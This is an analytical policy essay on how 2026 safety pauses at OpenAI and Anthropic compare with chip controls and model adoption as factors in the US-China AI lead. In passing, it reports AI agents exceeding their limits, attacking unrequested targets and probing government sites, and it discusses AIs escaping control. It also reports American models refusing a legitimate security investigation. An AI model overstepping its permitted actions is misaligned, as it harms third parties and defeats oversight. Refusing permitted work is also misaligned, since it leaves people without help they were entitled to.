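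A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It followed further incidents in which agents exceeded their limits, and it was broader than the first. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and stopped running them with tools, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). ChatGPT and the service for software developers were unaffected. OpenAI also abandoned the training run that had produced the latest incident and planned a new one with more alignment work. The pause therefore set OpenAI back by at least eleven days, since the company also lost any work from the abandoned run that it couldn't reuse.

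According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of TechCrunch reporting, OpenAI later said that this pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That is credible, but it's unclear from the claim which competitor gained. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared safety standards partly so that more careful companies don't fall behind. Such standards would mainly protect American companies from one another. A Chinese developer not bound by the standards would gain the same number of days whether only the leading American company paused or all of them did.

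### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The decision delays the model's development and may not affect customers for months, though some news coverage incorrectly called it a pause on a release.

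Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical employees from model building to safety and security work indefinitely, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were to follow (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The transfers could slow the company for longer than the postponed run does, because they are open-ended and the run already has a provisional start date.

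*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic's lead shrank by the full six weeks, it would lose between 12 and 23 per cent of its lead over China, but nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. A company that waits alone therefore mainly risks losing ground to other American companies.

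The true loss is probably much smaller, two or three days by Lifland's estimate. Amodei has a reason to present the sacrifice as large, since he wants credit for it and wants others to match it, and Lifland has a reason to present it as small, since he wants much stronger measures. But Lifland's figure at least comes from a published model. Each week of lost development does matter more than it used to. ABC News reported that METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic let examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

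Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day it announced the six-week delay. The company had listed on the stock market on November 19, raising $81 billion, and its shares had fallen below the $83 offer price the following week, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The delay cannot be credited with the whole rise, and perhaps not with any of it. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption, which may have impressed investors more. Still, the rise makes it unlikely that shareholders expected six weeks to ruin the company's position.

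Chinese developers also had delays during those weeks. If Z.ai doesn't release its overdue GLM-5.5 until 2027, it will have lost about as much time as Anthropic. The two delays affect different stages of work, so they don't offset each other exactly.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei has explained his reasons in two essays. In the first, from September 2026, he writes that he changed his mind about the pace of AI because AI had begun to speed up its own development and groups of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take control of computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

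He proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law might forbid a private agreement. Third, governments would seek an understanding with China and other authoritarian states, as far as they could verify it. Companies could keep training models under this proposal, but they would take long enough to make each one safe and have outsiders confirm it.

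In the second essay, published on November 30, Amodei turns this into principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and allow embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI and let the government block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities.

The limit on self-improvement would be a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic's own version is an experiment and lasts 14 days.

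If a company finished a significantly better model every three months, a 90-day wait would make each model available for research at about the time its successor was ready. The company's researchers would therefore always work with the previous generation. With a 14-day wait, they would have the newest model for about 11 weeks out of every 13.

Both essays treat China as a reason to limit the slowdown. Amodei rejects a full stop because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk that his plan was to spend six months of a two-year lead on safety. By late 2026 he was describing a lead of at most a year, and Anthropic's six-week delay is a smaller share of that than six months is of two years. The delay roughly follows his plan to use part of the lead for safety, although the US did not get the two-year lead he had hoped for.

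The first essay also claims that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. Coordination would plausibly preserve the companies' positions relative to each other, since all of them would slow together. But an agreement among American companies would not slow Chinese ones, unless the Chinese companies depend on American models or chips. Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and Mowshowitz lists three bills he supports for this purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Whether the United States would keep its lead therefore depends on how well such controls work.

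### Too much or far too little

The case against a company waiting alone is that no Chinese developer has promised to wait for Anthropic, and a careful company that waits may lose first place to a careless one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave an illustrative example in which AI has about an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly but only 60 per cent if someone else does, which would make stopping alone a bad bet.

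The same numbers can support a short delay. Suppose that Anthropic would otherwise be first, and that a delay raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 85 per cent if it stays first. If the chance is 60 per cent when someone else is first, the delay is worthwhile as long as it adds less than a 20 per cent risk of losing the lead, because 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 80. Six weeks might well add less risk than that, but several years would almost certainly add more. The result depends on the gap between 80 and 60, which is a guess about how much more careful Anthropic is than its rivals.

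A waiting period could give Chinese labs an advantage that a release delay would not. If a new model goes on sale during the wait, American researchers could not use it to build better models, but a Chinese company with a disguised account could, as Anthropic says Alibaba has already done with Claude. For 60 to 90 days, a Chinese lab might be able to make more use of an American model for AI research than the company that made it. Preventing this would require delaying the release for the same period.

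Parrack argues that slowing down could protect the lead. If China can steal a model's weights or copy its methods, an American lead can disappear overnight, and companies are not on course to secure themselves against a foreign government. Anthropic gave security as one of its two main reasons for the six-week delay. If a theft would erase a six-month lead, cutting the risk of such a theft by 23 percentage points would offset losing the full six weeks. If the delay shortened the lead by three days, as Lifland's model suggests, a cut of less than two points would be enough. Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed while the United States was slowing down, when opponents' fears would be most justified.

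Bauschard finds a contradiction in the first essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but also that a Chinese lead would be dangerous because China would control the AI. Bauschard asks why we should assume the United States would still control its own systems if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and armies. Both dangers can exist, since an AI system might be controllable for some years and then not. But the question is relevant to anyone who values each month of the lead without considering what state the technology will be in by the end of it.

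Other critics think Anthropic has done far too little. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it longer, and would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Mowshowitz calls the standard Anthropic is setting for the industry "woefully inadequate", and objects that the company is racing towards superintelligence to show others how to race safely. Nolan reports that on the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, more than 100 protesters stood outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on self-improving AI.

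These critics and the opponents of testing disagree about almost everything, but both give reasons to doubt that a few weeks matter much. If a six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, it adds very little safety and helps China very little. It is therefore hard to argue that the delay is trivial for safety but ruinous for the US lead. Both could still be true if the company wasted the time, or if customers and investors reacted badly to the announcement, which they have not done so far.

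### When waiting is cheap

A company that can choose when to pause will tend to do it when it would lose little of its lead, so the average voluntary pause shortens the lead less than a compulsory one would. Suppose a four-week pause loses a company 0 to 30 days of lead, depending on the moment, with every value equally likely. A company that pauses only when it would lose fewer than 10 days will lose 5 on average. Under a law that requires a pause for every model, it would lose 15 on average. Anyone who estimated the law's effect from the company's voluntary pauses would underestimate the loss by two-thirds.

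Several of the 2026 cases fit this pattern. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slower development in September. A leader has less to fear from a rule that holds everyone back, and Karpf concludes that the industry shouldn't be trusted to regulate itself. Altman suggested a joint pause to staff in the same month that OpenAI ran short of computing power. Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after raising $81 billion, when it no longer risked scaring off buyers of its new shares. By then, OpenAI had also lost several weeks.

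The delay may also have fit Anthropic's existing schedule. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. That is a reason to believe the delay is real, but not that it slowed Anthropic down.

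This criticism applies less to OpenAI's pauses. The company's policy and a series of incidents largely determined their timing, and the September pause interrupted a training run already under way. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that it was the second pause in three months, which is an unlikely schedule for a company to choose for convenience.

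Pauses forced by incidents, by contrast, overstate the setback from routine testing. They include the work of investigating what went wrong, repairing systems and abandoning projects, which a routine test of a sound model would not. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September could overstate the setback from an 11-day test, while Anthropic's six-week delay could understate the setback from a compulsory six-week postponement.

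Anthropic has said that it will extend the delay if it is still dissatisfied with its safeguards in January. An extension would be better evidence than the first six weeks if an American or Chinese rival had released a better model by then, because waiting would put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage.

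## Counts of chips and computing power

Amodei's case for slowing American companies down relies on the United States having other ways to hold China back, mainly limiting its supply of chips. Many analysts think the American lead in computing power will outlast any lead in models. It is also the lead that a testing rule affects least.

### Why a lead in compute lasts

A company with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. A company with a fixed supply of chips therefore falls behind quickly. McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, leaving hardware as the only clear American advantage.

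Rivals can match a model within months, as DeepSeek did with o1, but chips require factories that China can't yet build. American and allied export controls keep the best chipmaking equipment from Chinese manufacturers. McGuire thinks China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, is therefore stuck with a manufacturing process that Nvidia last used for a 2020 chip. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, notes that one of Huawei's newest AI chips, the Ascend 950PR, lags an Nvidia chip from 2022.

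Chinese companies have had to ration their services. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Z.ai cut sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their earlier level in January, and that ByteDance switched off a feature of its Doubao assistant over a holiday to save chips. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reported that DeepSeek began cutting off free users' long conversations in November. Companies that are rationing their services can't take on many Americans who tire of waiting for a model under review. But those Americans could still run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips.

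### How large the gap is

The best-known figure is that Huawei will produce about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. McGuire took each chip's processing performance from the two companies' published plans and multiplied it by the number of chips each company might make, assuming two million for Huawei and 6.75 million for Nvidia. On those assumptions, Huawei would make 30 per cent as many chips as Nvidia, and its average chip would be about a seventh as powerful.

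The 4 per cent figure uses a high estimate of the number of Huawei chips. McGuire's median case assumes half as many, which would put Huawei's share at about 2 per cent. Under the high estimate, Huawei's share falls to 2 per cent in 2027 because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

Both figures compare one year's output from two companies, and Nvidia sells to many countries, so neither is China's share of the world's computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. It estimates that the American advantage will be six- to sevenfold in 2027 without stricter enforcement of chip controls. That is far smaller than 25 to 1, mainly because Chinese companies also use American chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented.

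American companies also spend far more than Chinese ones. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank's own researchers that US firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. McGuire found that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and cited a Goldman Sachs projection that this would rise to nine times by 2027. But McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend little mainly because they can't get chips, so the gap in spending is partly a result of the gap in chips.

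### Two years of changing rules

In spring 2025, the Trump administration effectively banned Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, objected that the ban had already cost Nvidia $5.5 billion and would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. The administration later allowed H20 sales again, and on December 8, 2025, it announced it would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. McGuire estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

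Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reported in June that Chinese companies didn't get that boost, because Beijing would not let them buy the chips. In November, Nvidia stopped selling to China altogether.

Chinese developers relied instead on smuggled and rented chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Renting was legal because export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models on rented chips in Southeast Asia. According to Gizmochina (2026), the US government clarified in June 2026 that its chip limits also apply to Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese company could still rent chips from a foreign owner.

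A rule that took effect on November 19 closed much of that gap. Data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil now need a licence to host advanced chips for Chinese users, and existing sites have 90 days to get one (Parekh, 2026, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*). Days later, the Commerce Department blacklisted seven Southeast Asian entities, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

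Moonshot, which had trained Kimi K3 largely on chips abroad, dropped a planned $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia. At late-November rental prices, $150 million would have rented about 21 million chip-hours on Nvidia's B300. That is more than seven times the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3, and the B300 is much faster than the chips DeepSeek used. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects slower growth in its cloud business until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

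### Where the nine-month figure comes from

According to Parekh's summary of The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, DeepSeek researchers discussed the gap internally in October and thought Chinese models could fall nine months behind, up from about three to six, if American companies stopped distillation completely. Reports in late November made this sound like an effect of the new chip rule, but the estimate predates the rule and concerns distillation.

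The estimate therefore implies that ending distillation would add three to six months to the American lead. It doesn't include the effect of losing rented chips, which could widen the gap further. The researchers know their own training methods better than any outsider, but they haven't published a calculation behind their figure.

Moonshot's warning about losing its overseas compute is better evidence about chips than Z.ai's delay, which has more than one cause. The Business Times reports that safeguards against distillation had already held up GLM-5.5 before the new rule. If Moonshot went a year between major releases, its next one would be at least six months late, but the US lead over China would grow by less than that if another Chinese company released a good model in the meantime.

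### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026) forecasts a 12- to 24-month American lead by 2028 and estimates that American models were "at least several months" ahead in May 2026. It argues that Chinese labs have excellent researchers but too few chips, and have stayed close by getting around the chip controls and copying American models.

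In the first scenario, Congress and the administration stop both, and abilities that American models gain in 2028 reach China only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, they leave the gaps open or loosen the controls, and Chinese models stay a few months behind American ones. China then gains an advantage by adopting slightly weaker models faster across its economy and armed forces.

The paper also argues that a lead in compute grows over time. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to more efficient training methods, and better models then help them find the next method. The paper cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under tighter controls, but it doesn't show how that translates into a lead of 12 to 24 months. The effects of chips and distillation overlap, because a company needs chips to train on copied text.

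Anthropic would benefit from tighter chip controls because it competes with the Chinese companies and needs chips itself. The hourly price of renting a B300 fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and late November, while data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. But people at Chinese companies also say that chips matter. GovCon Wire quotes Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, telling a Beijing conference in January that the truth may be that "the gap is actually widening".

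The paper claims that a close race makes safety precautions less likely, a claim Aschenbrenner also made. On this view, chip controls would give the United States more time for testing. A 30-day review would take up 8 per cent of a 12-month lead and 4 per cent of a 24-month one.

### Reasons to doubt that chips decide the lead

Chinese companies have stayed much closer to the US in AI models than in chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rated the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing but only level with China in AI models. More efficient training partly explains this. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion. The Cipher Brief argues that export controls caused such progress by forcing Chinese companies to do more with less hardware.

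Anthropic replies that these gains have not made up for the shortage of chips. American companies can also adopt an efficient method once it is public and use it on more chips. Efficiency narrows the gap only if a Chinese company keeps its method secret or if extra compute brings diminishing returns.

Some of the best-known Chinese models were trained on American chips, which makes them weaker evidence against the importance of chips than they seem. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips, and Moonshot largely did the same with K3. Reports conflict about which chips DeepSeek used for V4. JPMorganChase mentions reports that it used Huawei chips, while Anthropic cites reports that it used banned American chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek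 Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. V4 came out in April, so his forecast makes it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model mainly on Huawei chips.

Electricity could also limit the American advantage, because companies can't use chips without enough power to run them. China leads in energy supply, and JPMorganChase warns that a widening energy gap constrains the US lead in hardware.

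A longer-term objection is that controls push China to build its own chip industry. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) thought the new limits would hurt Chinese companies in the short term but give China more reason to make its own chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in selling chips, argues that the United States should keep China dependent on American hardware. Anthropic answers that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips years before the controls, and that this spending has produced little at the frontier.

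Rhodium's forecasts for 2030 show how much depends on this dispute:

| US compute as a multiple of China's in 2030 | China's chip output grows slowly | China's chip output grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |
| Renting allowed through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns of the table. But if strict controls cause Chinese output to grow fast, the choice is between the top right and bottom left cells, and the US advantage is fivefold in both. Strict controls would then not increase the US lead in 2030, although they could still have widened it in the years before.

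### Chip policy and a 30-day review

Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement, including an end to H200 licences, would double the American compute advantage in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. If frontier training runs grow at McGuire's rate of 4.2-fold a year, they double in just under six months. By this rough measure, a country that loses half its compute would fall about six months behind where it would have been.

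This conversion probably overstates the effect. By the same rule, a sixfold advantage should already give the United States a lead of about 15 months, but benchmarks suggest four to seven. Chinese companies make up the difference by copying, using efficient methods, concentrating their chips on a few models, or following a path that others have found. If the effect of a doubling is reduced in the same proportion, it is worth one and a half to three months.

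| Change | Estimated effect on the US lead |
|---|---|
| American companies stop distillation completely (DeepSeek researchers) | 3 to 6 months longer |
| Washington stops distillation and closes gaps in chip controls (Anthropic) | 5 to 20 months longer by 2028, compared with a lead of four to seven months |
| Strict chip controls in 2027 (calculated from Rhodium Group and McGuire) | 1.5 to 6 months longer |
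| A 30-day review before release | 5 to 30 days shorter at first, perhaps more if delays carry over to later models |

Even the lowest of these estimates for chip policy is longer than a full 30-day review. None of the estimates is precise, and the largest comes from a company lobbying for the policy. An opponent of testing could also rightly reply that the United States can have strict chip controls without a review and keep the extra month too. But anyone who rejects a 30-day review to protect the lead has at least as much reason to support the controls.

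Chip controls deprive a Chinese company of chips it needs to build its next model, while a release delay leaves an American company with all of its chips. Even if a 30-day review stopped all development, the setback would be like permanently losing about 11 per cent of the company's compute, which would reduce a sixfold advantage to about 5.3-fold.

A delay could still waste some capacity. If a company set aside 10,000 B300s to serve a new model and left them idle during a 30-day review, it would waste about $52 million at the late-November rental price. A company short of chips would be more likely to use them for research or existing customers. It would lose more if the new model needed fewer chips per customer than the old one, because the review would keep the company using the less efficient model for another month.

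## Figures on who uses American and Chinese models

A country can own most of the world's AI chips and still gain little if its businesses and armed forces don't use the models that run on them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that national advantage comes mainly from spreading a technology through the economy, and much less from inventing it first. If he is right, the lead that matters most is in how widely AI is used, which is also the lead that a release delay affects most directly.

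### Ding's case for diffusion

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, then one of the most advanced industries, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to America's wide adoption of machine tools and interchangeable parts, and to its large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later Japan led in several electronics industries, but computers spread further through the American economy than through Japan's.

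Ding writes in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that more than ten such technologies were slow to spread. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and its main effects were on communications, transport and logistics. He also thinks China is bad at spreading technology. It has strong cloud computing companies, but its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate.

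If AI takes ten years to spread, a 30-day delay is less than 1 per cent of that time. Companies would spend most of the ten years training staff, reorganising work and connecting models to old software, and they can start all of this with the models they already have.

History may be a poor guide, though, if a very capable model can give a country a decisive advantage before most businesses start using it. Anthropic claims in its paper on 2028, which Ding was answering, that whoever controls a model with a new military ability can field it "in weeks, not years". Hacking is probably the best example, since a few specialists running many copies of a model could attack foreign networks without any change in the wider economy. AI research is another example, because only the developer has to adopt the model.

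Ding replies that the claim about weeks relies on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, and that people have exaggerated how much drones there use AI. On AI research, he cites three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy work, and he expects an economy or an army to need far longer to adjust. His argument is convincing for armies but less so for AI companies. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago suggests that a developer can reorganise quickly.

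Even so, the objection applies mainly to development delays, because the developer still has its model during a release delay. Making the public wait a few weeks would do lasting harm mainly if customers switched to a Chinese model in the meantime and never came back.

### Downloads, traffic and payments

Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for sharing open-weight models, according to a November report by the chairs of two House committees, cited in Bot Mutiny's *House Committees Say Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor Maker Anysphere Use Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, more than for any other family. These counts don't measure how many people use the models, since one downloaded copy may serve millions of people or none. They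 also leave out closed models, including most of the best American ones.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for open models in software projects, research papers and patents. Developers in the US and China took up new open models at similar rates at first, but growth levelled off sooner in the US. Researchers at American companies mention Chinese models fairly often in their papers, while US patents hardly mention them. Jin and colleagues suspect that applicants leave the names out of patents because of legal and political caution, which would mean that patents undercount use. Patent applications also usually stay secret for 18 months, so few published ones could yet mention the strongest Chinese models.

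Chinese models handled more than half of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, in the week to November 22, 2026. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and together they handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens developers sent that week, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026). The three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion. One DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion, nearly a third of all the traffic.

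The models rank differently by spending. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 per cent of what OpenRouter's customers spent on writing software to a plan, the largest category of spending. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 per cent.

Prices can explain most of this difference. In July, about 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Claude Fable 5, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). If customers had spent equal amounts on Fable and V4 Pro, V4 Pro would have produced 98 per cent of the words. Token counts are therefore a reasonable guide to how much text each country's models produce, but not to which developers earn the money to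 build more data centres.

OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. TBPN Digest (2026) put it at 1 to 2 per cent of the world's tokens in February, and noted that developers who use closed models mostly buy from the companies that make them. People who use a marketplace like to shop around, so they probably switch more readily than most customers.

Payment data has the opposite bias and undercounts the use of Chinese models. According to Ramp, more than 40 per cent of American businesses paid Anthropic in the summer of 2026, but a company that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers isn't counted as a Chinese developer's customer. Interviews suggest that this use was still modest at large firms. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found in August that open-weight models were far from the norm there, though they were more popular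 in highly regulated industries. A PwC executive said that clients constantly asked about open-weight models but that he didn't yet see them in use at scale.

The most quoted figure about start-ups, 80 per cent, has been repeated without an important condition. Memorandum, a newsletter, reports an estimate by the investor Martin Casado that a US start-up pitching a product built on open weights has roughly an 80 per cent chance of using a Chinese model. A letter from the Office of Senator Cotton cites a report that nearly 80 per cent of all US start-ups build on Chinese models, which looks like Casado's estimate without the restriction to open weights. If a quarter of start-ups used open weights, his estimate would mean that about 20 per cent of all start-ups used Chinese ones.

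Counts of users are weak evidence of whose models people use. The American Spectator's *American Dominance in AI Starts With Open-Weight Models* cites Microsoft's finding that 28 per cent of working-age Americans use generative AI. If that is roughly right, whatever keeps the other 72 per cent from using it matters more to the spread of AI than a month's wait for the next model.

### What the House chairs found

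The best evidence on individual companies comes from that November report, published by the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, both Republicans who want fewer American companies to use Chinese models. They began investigating in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). They added the delivery company DoorDash in July.

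Airbnb runs modified Qwen models on American servers for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model. DoorDash had 25 families of Chinese models in more than trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs.

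These real deployments are more informative than download counts. But the chairs picked three companies as illustrations, so the report can't show how common such use is.

The chairs compare the trend to the spread of cheap telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE through American networks. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairs also worry about the terms of use. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

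American companies' use of Chinese models can benefit the US as well as China. Ding thinks a country becomes strong when AI spreads through its economy, as it does when Airbnb uses Qwen to answer customers. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer anything, but American AI companies lose some sales and the US may take on security risks.

The chairs attribute the adoption of Chinese models to their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and to the lack of a competitive American open-weight model. The best American one ranked tenth in the comparison they used, behind six Chinese models. Testing didn't cause that gap. The government's review framework excludes open-weight models, so it wouldn't delay an American open-weight alternative either.

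### Why companies choose Chinese models

Price is the reason most often given for using Chinese models. The gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, fell from about 50 per cent to minus 50 per cent by June because of what it paid for models. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the margin turned positive again after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, which is Chinese. *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes other companies making the same switch to Chinese models.

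Many companies keep an American model for the hardest parts of a job. Cursor put the cost of building a web browser from scratch at a little over $10,000 if OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did everything, and $1,339 if its own Composer shared the work with Claude Opus 4.8. Launching a $50 model earlier would not win back a customer who left to save money, unless the model finished the job with far less text.

Companies also want control over their own copy of a model. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that customers want to keep their data to themselves and avoid depending on one provider. Microsoft sells the cloud services that many of these customers would use to run their copies, but buyers give similar reasons. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear told Kulp that he also saw a risk in paying an AI lab that might later launch a competing product. Releasing a closed model earlier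 would not remove these drawbacks.

People who might lose access to an AI product probably have more reason to want a copy that nobody can take away. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers copied open-source AI projects much more often around the dates of major American restrictions, while copying by American developers hardly changed. The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove that the restrictions caused the increase. A sudden shutdown like Fable's creates far more fear of losing access than a planned review would.

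Refusals matter in a few fields, above all security. In July 2026, Hugging Face staff investigating a break-in turned to a Chinese open-weight model after the American models they tried refused the task. The request was legitimate, but a defender's text about a cyberattack is hard for a safeguard to distinguish from an attacker's.

A newer American model with the same safeguards would have refused too, so a release delay didn't hurt Hugging Face. It would have benefited from faster approval for defenders to use a version without the safeguards, as Anthropic's partners do with Mythos 5. Testing can still make refusals more common if reviewers demand changes like the classifier that came with Fable's return. Opponents of testing could fairly count any customers lost to those refusals as a harm of testing.

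Anyone, including criminals, can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. According to the House report, doing this to Z.ai's newest open model cost about $4,400 and cut the share of requests it refused from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

That leaves customers who choose a Chinese model because the American one they would have preferred isn't out yet. The closest example is DoorDash, whose AI lab found that both Kimi K2.6 and Fable 5 did better than the Anthropic models it had been using, and cost less, according to Quartz (2026). If a review had delayed Fable 5 by another month, the Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, might have been the only one of the two that DoorDash could buy. This is the only reason companies give that a shorter review would remove, and it appears far less often than price.

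### How quickly companies switch

Even customers who leave during a review do little lasting damage if they return when the new model comes out. The technologist Ben Werdmuller thinks they can easily return. In *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* (2026), he argues that a developer can connect a program to a different model and keep the same prompts, and that the contracts and business software around the model are what tie customers down.

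DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take it up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. A company that builds a Chinese model deep into its product during a 30-day review may well keep it for longer than the review lasted. Replacing it would still be much faster than in the Huawei case, where workers had to take down physical equipment. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairs' warning that removing Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. That might be true of the whole economy, because downloaded models are hard to trace, but DoorDash's estimate doesn't suggest it for a single company.

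Leadership on OpenRouter changes often. Data from the investor Tunguz show that DeepSeek led early among open models, followed by MiniMax and Kimi around the start of 2026, and then by models from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent. In the week to November 22, traffic to the three leading American models rose by 30 per cent, while traffic to the six Chinese ones fell by 7 per cent. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so this is weak evidence about how readily a bank or a hospital would switch. But it shows that Chinese developers have trouble keeping customers too. The available data show no lasting exodus after the 19 days without Fable in June.

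The number of companies that a delay could lock in to Chinese models depends on how many are choosing a model at the time. If each company picked a model for an embedded system once every two years, about 4 per cent would choose during a 30-day delay. If one in ten of those took a Chinese model because the new American one was late, American developers would lose 0.4 per cent of companies for up to two years. With four such delays a year, about 3 per cent of companies would be using a Chinese model for this reason at any one time.

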